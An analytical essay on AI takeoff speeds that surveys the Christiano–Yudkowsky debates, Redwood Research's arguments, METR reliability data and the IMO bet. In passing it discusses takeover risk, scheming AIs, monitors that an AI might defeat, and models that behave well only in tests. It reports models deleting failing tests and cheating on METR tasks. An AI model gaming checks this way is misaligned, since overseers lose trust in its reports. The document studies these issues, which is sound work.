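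Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked for a citation for the claim and said it was false so far for chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming, recognising dogs in pictures and buying things online. He said it was roughly true of Go only if playing Go "at all" meant beating one of the top thousand professionals. He suggested that "very soon afterwards" would have to mean typically within ten years and often within a few.

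A defender of the essay called the passage hyperbolic and largely accepted Greenblatt's account of the dates. But he thought it still made an important point, that people wrongly assume skilled humans are near the top of what is possible. He also offered a narrower reading, using the example of someone who needs a program that recognises dogs with an error rate below 10 percent. A program with a higher error rate can't do this job at all, and the first program that can do it is immediately faster and cheaper than any person and never gets tired.

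This makes the sentence defensible by changing what it means to outstrip people. The program need not recognise dogs any better than a skilled human does. An AI researcher that outstripped people only in this sense, by doing work of ordinary human quality very quickly and at low cost, would be almost exactly what OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to build.

The defender proposed a milder version, in which humans usually stop being able to compete "within just a handful of years" of AI becoming competitive with professionals. He asked whether the core point would remain. Greenblatt found the rewording reasonable, but Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, replied that it would make the argument for an AI takeover substantially more complicated. If AIs about as good as people at software engineering, machine-learning research, computer security and other remote work exist for several years before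 wildly superhuman ones, then superintelligence arrives in a world very different from today's. He gave several reasons why this matters:

- It is much harder to predict how things will go, because superintelligence will arrive in a less familiar world.
- It will be far more obvious that AI is a huge deal, so human-level AI could serve as an alarm.
- People may be able to do a lot of research with these AIs, including research on alignment.
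- They can study the AIs to find out when serious misalignment occurs, and try ways of preventing it.
- They can use human-level AIs to protect themselves against superintelligence, for instance by giving them tasks they would not trust a superintelligence with.
- These AIs may themselves be misaligned. People could probably keep them under control, but they would have to deal with this risk too.

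Christiano warned in 2022 that there may be no such alarm. He thought people might well not agree that AI was catastrophically dangerous until it already posed a serious risk each year. Several years of human-level AI would give people a chance to notice the danger, but would not guarantee that they acted on it.

The defender agreed that gradual progress would give such work a better chance, but doubted that a three-year period would change the conclusion. One critic answered that a period that long would make the analysis much more complicated, and that takeover then looked about a third as likely. He did not show how he reached that figure, so it is best read as a rough judgement. Even if it is right, the danger remains large. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments don't intervene aggressively soon, and a third of that is still over 30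 percent. Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 percent.

Another critic, describing how things could go well, gave about a 60 percent chance that AIs won't scheme (secretly work against their developers) until somewhat after they outperform top human experts at nearly everything. People might then have a decent amount of time to get useful conceptual research out of these AIs and hand alignment work to them. He put the chance of all this happening at roughly 35 percent. In this scenario, the most useful AIs are already beyond the human range, and people can still use them because they haven't started scheming.

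A second defender thought people who hope to use such a period are too confident about what it will look like. He listed several hopes, such as a breakthrough in understanding how models work internally or a pause just before superintelligence, and thought that if one failed, the others probably would too. He also saw little reason for a short introduction to discuss the speed of takeoff if fast and slow takeoff probably lead to the same outcome. Shlegeris replied that even if two years with human-level AI were not enough to save anyone, an argument that omitted those years would be missing a step.

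### Yudkowsky's dragon

Yudkowsky then denied that gradual progress removes the main difficulty. He asked readers to imagine raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn down their city. Whatever they learn from the harmless baby has to work the first time on the adult. It makes no difference whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, or whether there are a hundred dragons with a hundred owners. At some point people have to rely on methods they could test only while failure was survivable.

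Christiano had agreed in 2022 that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but he thought they could learn from experiments and failures before it. He also thought AI need not leap drastically from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training it as its intelligence gradually increases.

Shlegeris made a similar argument. He agreed that some risk is unavoidable, but said that Yudkowsky had not shown that failure was likely. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though nobody tested it there. Whether a method carries over depends on what changes. Shlegeris noted that AIs might start wanting to overthrow people and might become able to do it, but he saw no strong reason why both changes should happen at about the same level of ability.

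If AIs become able to overpower people long before they want to, people will have AIs that are more capable than they are and not working against them. If the wish comes long before the ability, people can study hostile AIs while they are still weak and try ways of making them less hostile.

One commenter objected to the second half of this, arguing that hostile AIs weak enough to study safely may be too different from the powerful AIs that matter later. He compared the problem to a satellite that engineers can test only in a mode that runs largely different software from the one used at launch. A superintelligence would know whether it had a real chance to take over, so its good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence of how it would behave when given a real chance. Shlegeris answered that developers can set up such tests for AIs weaker than superintelligence and improve their methods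 there.

Yudkowsky illustrated his pessimism with a hypothetical in which two dozen things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. People notice early signs of 12, foresee another 6 and deliberately test for them, and are surprised by the last 6. If the surprises break one-third of their solutions, he wrote, everyone dies.

A reply pointed out that this depends on how many of the safeguards have to work. If each of three safeguards has an independent two-thirds chance of surviving, all three survive about 30 percent of the time, but at least one survives about 96 percent of the time. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows if every safeguard has to work, but one may be enough if, say, each is a monitor that can trigger a shutdown. The 96 percent figure also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and a clever AI trying to defeat all of them might find a weakness they share.

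Shlegeris also questioned why two dozen things would change at once, since machine learning does not normally advance in such jumps. Yudkowsky's examples included AIs becoming smarter than any individual human, AIs becoming smarter than humanity, and each generation of models building the next. If progress is gradual, these changes could come one at a time, giving people a chance to adapt to each.

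Shlegeris made a fairly modest claim about existing methods. He imagined researchers repeatedly improving their ways of stopping AI from cheating on its training tasks, seeing them work, and slowly scaling up until AI could basically replace AI researchers. He thought those methods would then probably work for one more tenfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.

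That may not be enough to reach superintelligence. A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 1* expected each tenfold increase in computing power to add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability once AI matches top humans, and suggested that a strongly superhuman AI might be 3 standard deviations above the best human. At that rate, reaching it would take about 300 times as much computing power. If effective computing power counts the same way, one tenfold step would cover less than half the distance. Researchers would then have to check and repair their methods at least twice more, with help from the AI they had just built.

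Developers would also have to stop for long enough to do the bootstrapping. A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues that better training data, for example from systems that practise against copies of themselves, might bring a jump to superintelligence after a period of gradual progress. It would then be hard to stop at an AI that can do research on its own but is not yet much more capable than people. Yudkowsky doubted that developers would stop. He pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was already deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code, and that nobody had halted AI development until they had a remedy.

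## The case that rare failures keep AI near human performance for years

An AI can do a task well nine times out of ten and still be too unreliable to do it alone. Some people therefore expect AI to match typical human performance fairly early but to take years longer to eliminate its rare errors. Until then, people would have to supervise it, and it would remain about as useful as a human worker. Christiano also expects a long useful stage, but for a different reason.

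### Self-driving cars

In 1986, Carnegie Mellon University built a van that could drive itself. In 1995, two of the university's researchers rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a car whose computer did about 98 percent of the steering, while they worked the pedals. Ten years later, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 25 years after the trip to San Diego.

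The last 2 percent took so long partly because people rarely crash. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. Human drivers would therefore have had about 860 injury crashes over that distance, or one every 255,000 miles. A car that needs help with 2 percent of the distance needs it for one mile in 50. Even if only one in a hundred of those miles would have ended in an injury crash without help, the car on its own would have one every 5,000 miles, about 50 times as often as a human driver.

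Waymo's cars were already safer than people by the time they had driven enough for a comparison. Waymo (2023) reported that its cars had two collisions of the kind people normally report to the police in their first million driverless miles. After around 22 million miles, the cars had 73 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. Over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas (Waymo, 2026).

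The 94 percent figure is less certain than it looks, because it compares about three crashes with an expected 48. Two more crashes would have lowered it to about 90 percent. The data are too limited to show much about deaths, since American drivers cause only a little over one per 100 million miles. According to Quartz (2026), the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, though the research behind the figures has passed peer review. Waymo has therefore outperformed human drivers on part of the driving they do.

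For decades before self-driving cars were as reliable as people, they could do most of the driving with a person watching. Waymo would hardly have removed the drivers from cars that crashed as often as humans, so published results start above human level. Rather than a long period in which AI and people are equally reliable, bootstrapping needs a period in which AI can do most of the research with a person watching.

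Reliable self-driving cars also took time to spread. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By 2026 its cars were driving more than four million miles a week.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, worked on self-driving at Tesla for about five years. In October 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he applied that experience to AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. He called progress a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has reached the first nine, 99 percent is the second, and 99.9 percent is the third.

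Each additional nine of reliability cuts the failure rate to a tenth. Karpathy thought his team at Tesla had gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, a system that works 90 percent of the time would need roughly seven to ten years to reach 99.999 percent. He said this was why he was very unimpressed by demonstrations. He thought most software, except for casual projects, also had to meet high safety standards.

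The rule is one engineer's impression of one product, and he wasn't sure how many nines the team had gained. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, later nines could take less time than earlier ones if a company hires more engineers or AI does some of the engineering.

### How METR measures reliability

METR's time horizon comes closest to measuring this for AI agents. It is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the time horizon is not how long the AI itself works.

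METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program can score each one. METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable human time and uses an estimate. Each model then attempts every task six times.

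METR fits a curve to the results in which a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), where *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is therefore *h*(1/4)^(1/β).

METR (2026) put the 50 percent horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter. That would be less than a minute for GPT-4 and 10 to 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values for later models, as of October 2026. The last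 column divides the 80 percent horizon by the 50 percent horizon.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
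| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50 percent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80 percent horizon. So a model can get much better at hard tasks without becoming more dependable on easier ones. But the margins of error are wide, so the ranking of any two models may be wrong.

Kwa and colleagues found that the two horizons had grown at nearly the same pace since 2019, with the 50 percent horizon doubling every 207 days and the 80 percent horizon every 204 days. METR's current estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 is about 129 days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the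 human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

A doubling of the time horizon may not mean the same amount of progress each time either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

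METR says the tasks behind these figures can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, so a few results determine the task length at which a model's estimated success rate falls to 50 percent. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The error range for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours.

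Cheating makes estimates of AI time horizons more uncertain. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its time horizon would be about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

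### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need. Success then falls with task length as a radioactive substance decays. If T50 is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

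0.5^(*t*/T50).

Setting this equal to a success rate *p* and solving for *t* gives *t* = T50 × log₂(1/*p*). The 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is 0.0145 times it. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person one hour would complete 99 percent of those that take 52 seconds.

An AI system that completes one-hour tasks 50 percent of the time would need to complete tasks of about 69 hours at that same rate before it could do one-hour tasks 99 percent of the time. That increase in task length is 6.1 doublings, which would take about two years at one doubling every four months, or about three and a half years at the older pace of one every seven months.

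The model also produces something like Karpathy's rule, with each nine taking a roughly constant time. Once failures are rare, doubling the horizon halves the failure rate on tasks of a fixed length. Another nine is a tenfold cut in failures, which takes about 3.3 doublings and would take about 13 months at the current pace. Karpathy estimated slower progress for Tesla.

But by the time the agent completes 99 percent of one-hour tasks, it also completes half of the tasks that take almost two working weeks. It might still fail too often to do the short tasks unsupervised, even while it improves quickly at long ones. So rare failures can delay the replacement of human workers without keeping the AI's other abilities near human level.

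Real agents appear to be less reliable than Ord's model predicts. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. The model gives a ratio of 0.32, which would put the 80 percent horizon at about an hour and a half. Every ratio in the table above is also below 0.32.

METR's curve would then imply a longer wait for high reliability. If we extend it to 99 percent with the steepness measured for Opus 4.5, going from 50 to 99 percent reliability takes about 8.6 doublings on the newer tasks and 11.3 on the original ones, or roughly three to four years at four months per doubling. These figures are only rough. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

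Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Compared with his first model's predictions, they do better on tasks longer than the 50 percent horizon and worse on shorter ones.

Zhao (2026) replies in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can't support that conclusion. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within each task, but some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Among the longest tasks, the agent will mostly complete the easier ones, so the average failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task. Zhao instead compared repeated runs of the same task. For five leading models on METR's original tasks, this comparison gave evidence against a falling failure rate, but it relied on assumptions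 the data couldn't confirm. On the newer tasks, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

### When failure is cheap

An AI doing research can often discard a failed experiment and try again, as a human researcher can, but a self-driving car can't undo hitting a pedestrian. If an AI succeeds at half its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise success, then at least one of seven attempts will succeed 99.2 percent of the time. Retrying would then achieve in an afternoon the reliability that a single attempt would reach only after two or more years of progress.

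In METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts could therefore help only with the tasks that had mixed results, and GPT-5 would still fail at about a third. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent.

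This weakens the idea that rare, random slips hold AI back. A model that fails a task every time is probably missing some skill, which is a different problem from unreliability. Consistent failure can also make an unreliable model more useful than its average success rate suggests, because people can stop giving it tasks it always fails and rely on it for tasks it always completes. But they have to be able to tell these tasks apart in advance, and there is no record of earlier runs for a new research problem.

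Retries also help only if there is a reliable way to check the results. In Anthropic's August experiment, Claude Sonnet 5's failed attempts did little harm because the alignment tests identified its best attempt. But the cheating in METR's long tasks shows that an agent can pass an automatic check without doing the work, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. In alignment research, a convincing but wrong result could be built into the next model.

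Some research can't be checked automatically. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People have to spend time checking each extra attempt at such work, so rare failures matter more than in coding or mathematics, and people are likely to stay involved for longer.

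AI also looks less reliable on real work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated from company data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference comes from how METR measures task length. Its professionals start with little background knowledge, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

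A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the current pace. But Naam says OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If growth stays that slow, ordinary research work will still need people for years, and AI will still be useful to them.

Unreliable AI could also shorten this stage by helping to speed up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation inside the company, found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by an index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as a research assistant under human direction. If the same speed-up applied to time horizons,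 the two years Ord's model gives for going from 50 to 99 percent would shrink to about 13 months.

Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other resources explains much of the improvement. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If models are improving only twice as fast, the staff probably overestimate the benefit or something else limits progress.

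Unreliable AI can still be dangerous. Unreliability makes long secret plans harder, since a plan with 20 steps that each work 95 percent of the time succeeds only 36 percent of the time, and one failure may expose it. But an AI that can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. If each attempt to break into a computer system has an independent 1 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Defenders may stop the AI first if they notice the failed attempts and respond in time. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, when METR's 80 percent horizons were still at most a few hours.

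By November 2026, even Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff, was alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. The article calls this an outlier and says that most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years. These risks don't depend on AI being as reliable as a driverless car, because an attacker can accept far more failures than a passenger can.

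## The 2021 debates and how their predictions turned out

From September to November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky used written chats to try to turn their disagreement into forecasts that could prove one of them wrong. MIRI published the chats alongside Yudkowsky's conversations with Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, joined some of the chats, as did Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Beth Barnes, who later founded METR. After months of trying, Christiano and Yudkowsky had found one clear bet, on a mathematics competition for teenagers.

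### How long AI would spend near human level

In September, when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that AI would "move slowly through the human range on many tasks." He expected AI's output in each field to rise gradually until it was comparable to people's. Takeoff would follow after roughly the time AI needed to become twice as useful, which he guessed was about a year rather than weeks.

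Christiano cared most about the point at which AI would make people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. Doubling the speed of research again might then take another six months, and the next doubling three months. Yudkowsky found this hard to picture. When Christiano spoke of AI doing all of AI research, Yudkowsky replied that it sounded like something that happens after the end of the world.

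Yudkowsky was less dismissive of a short intermediate stage. When he talked with Christiano and Cotra a week later, he could imagine an odd period, lasting perhaps two years or three months, in which "half-genius systems" existed, though he thought regulation would stop the economy from making much use of them. Cotra pointed out that this was not so far from Christiano's view. Yudkowsky had said before that AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours if it was already improving itself rapidly, or in a couple of years if progress was more like scaling up a game-playing program. Christiano expected the transition to take about a couple of years.

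Christiano gave almost no chance to a scenario in which an AI improves itself to superintelligence in two hours. He argued that an AI that could do it in two years would come first, and he thought it would come years earlier. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but not about the gap. If the gap is less than two years, the slower AI will still be improving itself when the faster one overtakes it.

Yudkowsky objected in general that smooth inputs need not have smooth effects. Besides the uranium pile in Chicago, he cited the attacks of 11 September 2001. No one had to kill 100 people by flying a small plane into a building before others could kill 3,000 with large ones. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. People took about 10,000 years, an instant on the timescale of evolution, to get from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building crude AI. By analogy, he said,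 AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might come only a month before AI that is great at it. He did not explain how he converted evolutionary time into months, so the analogy supports a short gap better than any particular length.

Christiano answered that if such jumps were common enough to expect at the end, some should already be visible in AI. So they argued over whether there had been any.

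### AlphaGo and EfficientZero

Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. He thought it had broken the trend in Go and surprised people who expected smooth progress.

Christiano compared AlphaGo with a graph from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. A stone is the difference in strength between strong amateurs that a one-stone handicap would even out. The best programs of 2012 played like good amateurs. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional was four or five stones stronger, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during the game. That version was therefore roughly on trend. It was only one or two stones weaker than the best humans.

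AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, made a much larger jump, gaining about another eight stones. Christiano also measured the progress in Elo, a rating scale that predicts how often one player beats another. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and for ratings that exaggerate differences at the top, he estimated that it was about ten years ahead.

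So AI reached the top of the human range in Go only slightly early, but soon went far beyond it. Christiano attributed the jump to earlier neglect, because individual programmers had written most Go programs until a large laboratory took over. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone had used the graph to predict AlphaGo's success. He recalled that skilled forecasters had given it a 20 percent chance of beating Lee, and admitted that he hadn't disagreed with them.

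In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about a newer case, the EfficientZero system, which learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had used 200 million frames, though it reached a higher level. Yudkowsky said that if the result was as large as it looked, it straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view of present-day AI.

Going by frame counts, EfficientZero seemed to be an improvement of up to 2,000 times. But the writer Gwern Branwen estimated that an efficient version of MuZero would need only about four times as many frames to match it. Christiano guessed that the field had improved fourfold and then twofold in the two preceding years, so he considered another fourfold gain unremarkable. He also noted that few people worked on learning from so little play, and that MuZero hadn't held the record for it. DeepMind published a similar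 result within weeks.

Karnofsky asked whether Yudkowsky really thought a fourfold gain would falsify anything. Yudkowsky said no, since that much in two years was normal for software, and told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point". He also warned, fairly, that even if progress is jerky, almost every week will look smooth, so Christiano would collect small points most of the time and Yudkowsky would win larger ones every year or two. A few years of smooth progress are therefore weak evidence about whether there will be a jump at the end.

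### The crowded field

In the discussion of EfficientZero, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on the research that leads to world-changing AI being mainstream rather than neglected. Christiano said it definitely depended on something like that.

The assumption has two parts. When many people work on a problem and make steady progress, giant jumps are rare. And when a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will work on it. Christiano claimed only that both are typically true. Even language modelling in 2021 was not very competitive by his standards, because the semiconductor industry was thousands of times larger.

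A commenter on the transcript objected that the prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers started, flight as a whole was fairly crowded because others were building balloons and airships, but heavier-than-air flight was not. If a small group invents a new kind of AI, someone could always say afterwards that this kind had been neglected. Christiano replied that a new technology usually starts out worse than what it replaces, and that in areas that matter, investors notice it and spend heavily before it catches up. His claim can be checked, because the spending should come before the breakthrough has its largest effects.

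He put the chance of a fast takeoff, which he defined in terms of economic growth, at about 30 percent. He gave the more extreme version that Yudkowsky imagines a 10 to 20 percent chance.

Spending has since moved closer to what Christiano expected. Yudkowsky had said that once spending on particular projects to build general AI passed $50 billion, outsiders should take it as weak evidence that the world looked more like Christiano's than his. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. They may not spend the full amount, and the data centres also serve ordinary customers, but language models are now plainly a crowded field. If they lead to superintelligence, Christiano's assumption will have held. If the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects gets there first from a small research programme, the assumption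 will have failed, however much was spent on language models.

A related forecast by Christiano was badly wrong. He expected competitors to wear down the large markup on Nvidia's AI chips, and was happy to bet that its shares would do worse than those of TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and others. By the end of 2024, Nvidia's shares had risen roughly sixfold, while TSMC's had less than doubled. Heavy investment in a field evidently doesn't always erode a leader's advantage within a few years. This matters for takeoff because he expects many competitors to be close behind the leader.

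### The forecasts for 2024

In November, Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and converse almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was that real-time translation would be about as good as a bilingual person one standard deviation above average typing the translation as fast as they can. He thought spoken translation would probably exist too, but with longer delays and at higher cost. He guessed that Google would have a reasonably large lead and that translation of this quality would cost about a cent a word.

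He was roughly right about what translators could do, and if anything too cautious. Leike already called language models vastly better than humans at translation in 2023, and OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation in May 2024. That month, translating text with OpenAI's newest model cost hundreds of times less than a cent a word. Google had no large lead, because general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic were also excellent translators.

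Yudkowsky gave no numbers, but he had remarked that GPT-3 seemed to understand text well enough to translate very well, if someone knew how to get at that knowledge. That was a good guess, and not very different from Christiano's, which was a large language model with extra training on translation. Both men foresaw good translation, so its arrival is little help in deciding which of them is right about takeoff. It does show that AI could become excellent at one valuable skill without reaching human level at most others.

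For self-driving cars, Christiano gave odds:

- Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024: one in three.
- If it did, Waymo would also have opened in a lot of cities: two in three.
- If it did not, Waymo would have opened in about half of America's big cities: one in ten.

He therefore gave a 60 percent chance (two-thirds times nine-tenths) that Tesla would fail and Waymo would stay small. This is what happened. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still needed a driver to watch the road, and Waymo offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

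The forecast was sensible, but one result can't show whether the odds were right, and Yudkowsky gave no odds to compare them with. Slow progress in driving also fits both views. Christiano expects a long, difficult effort in areas where many people work, while Yudkowsky said self-driving cars could still arrive during ten years without general AI, because people can make a lot of progress by training on huge amounts of data.

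### The wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to try to solve three problems, worth seven points each. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), Christiano set out the predictions he and Yudkowsky had made the previous November. Christiano put the chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8 percent. Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

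Christiano separately gave a 4 percent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. The hardest problem normally meant problem 6, but it meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Yudkowsky made no corresponding prediction.

The stakes were reputation rather than money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If it didn't, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92 percent chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84.

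In 2024, two DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one short of gold, and took up to three days on some problems. They solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but not problem 3. Under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted his criteria for judging the result on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a form that a computer can check, but it had to keep to the time limit and would get no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. The market probability of gold was then 45 percent.

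In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems within the time limit, writing its proofs in ordinary language. Five full solutions are worth 35 points, the threshold for gold that year. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its model's proofs. Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve in Yudkowsky's favour.

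Neither model solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem that was also the hardest under the rule, so the event Christiano had given a 4 percent chance didn't happen. Five contestants got full marks, so in July 2025 AI was within the human range but below the top contestants. The mathematician Daniel Litt later said in an interview in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every leading model had won gold on the most recent contest.

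### What the wager shows about takeoff

Christiano had said in advance that if AI won gold, he might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent. These are large changes, and the first implies that he thought AI was 2.3 times as likely to win gold in a world headed for a hard takeoff as in one that was not.

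In the same post, he gave good reasons for caution. He had never worked in the field, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and investment in theorem proving had been low, so a surprise there was little evidence about crowded fields. In the discussion under the post, he wrote that he thought most people working in deep learning would give a probability even higher than 16 percent. This made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual position. If many researchers with different views of takeoff would have won the same bet, winning it is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

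Just before the result, Christiano reassessed his forecast. He had at first thought 2025 totally out of reach, then raised his odds later that week after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. He called this a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, and thought this bias and a wish to be consistent had kept his final estimate too low. He also said, though, that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would win gold in an easy year, but language models won it in a year when gold required five complete solutions.

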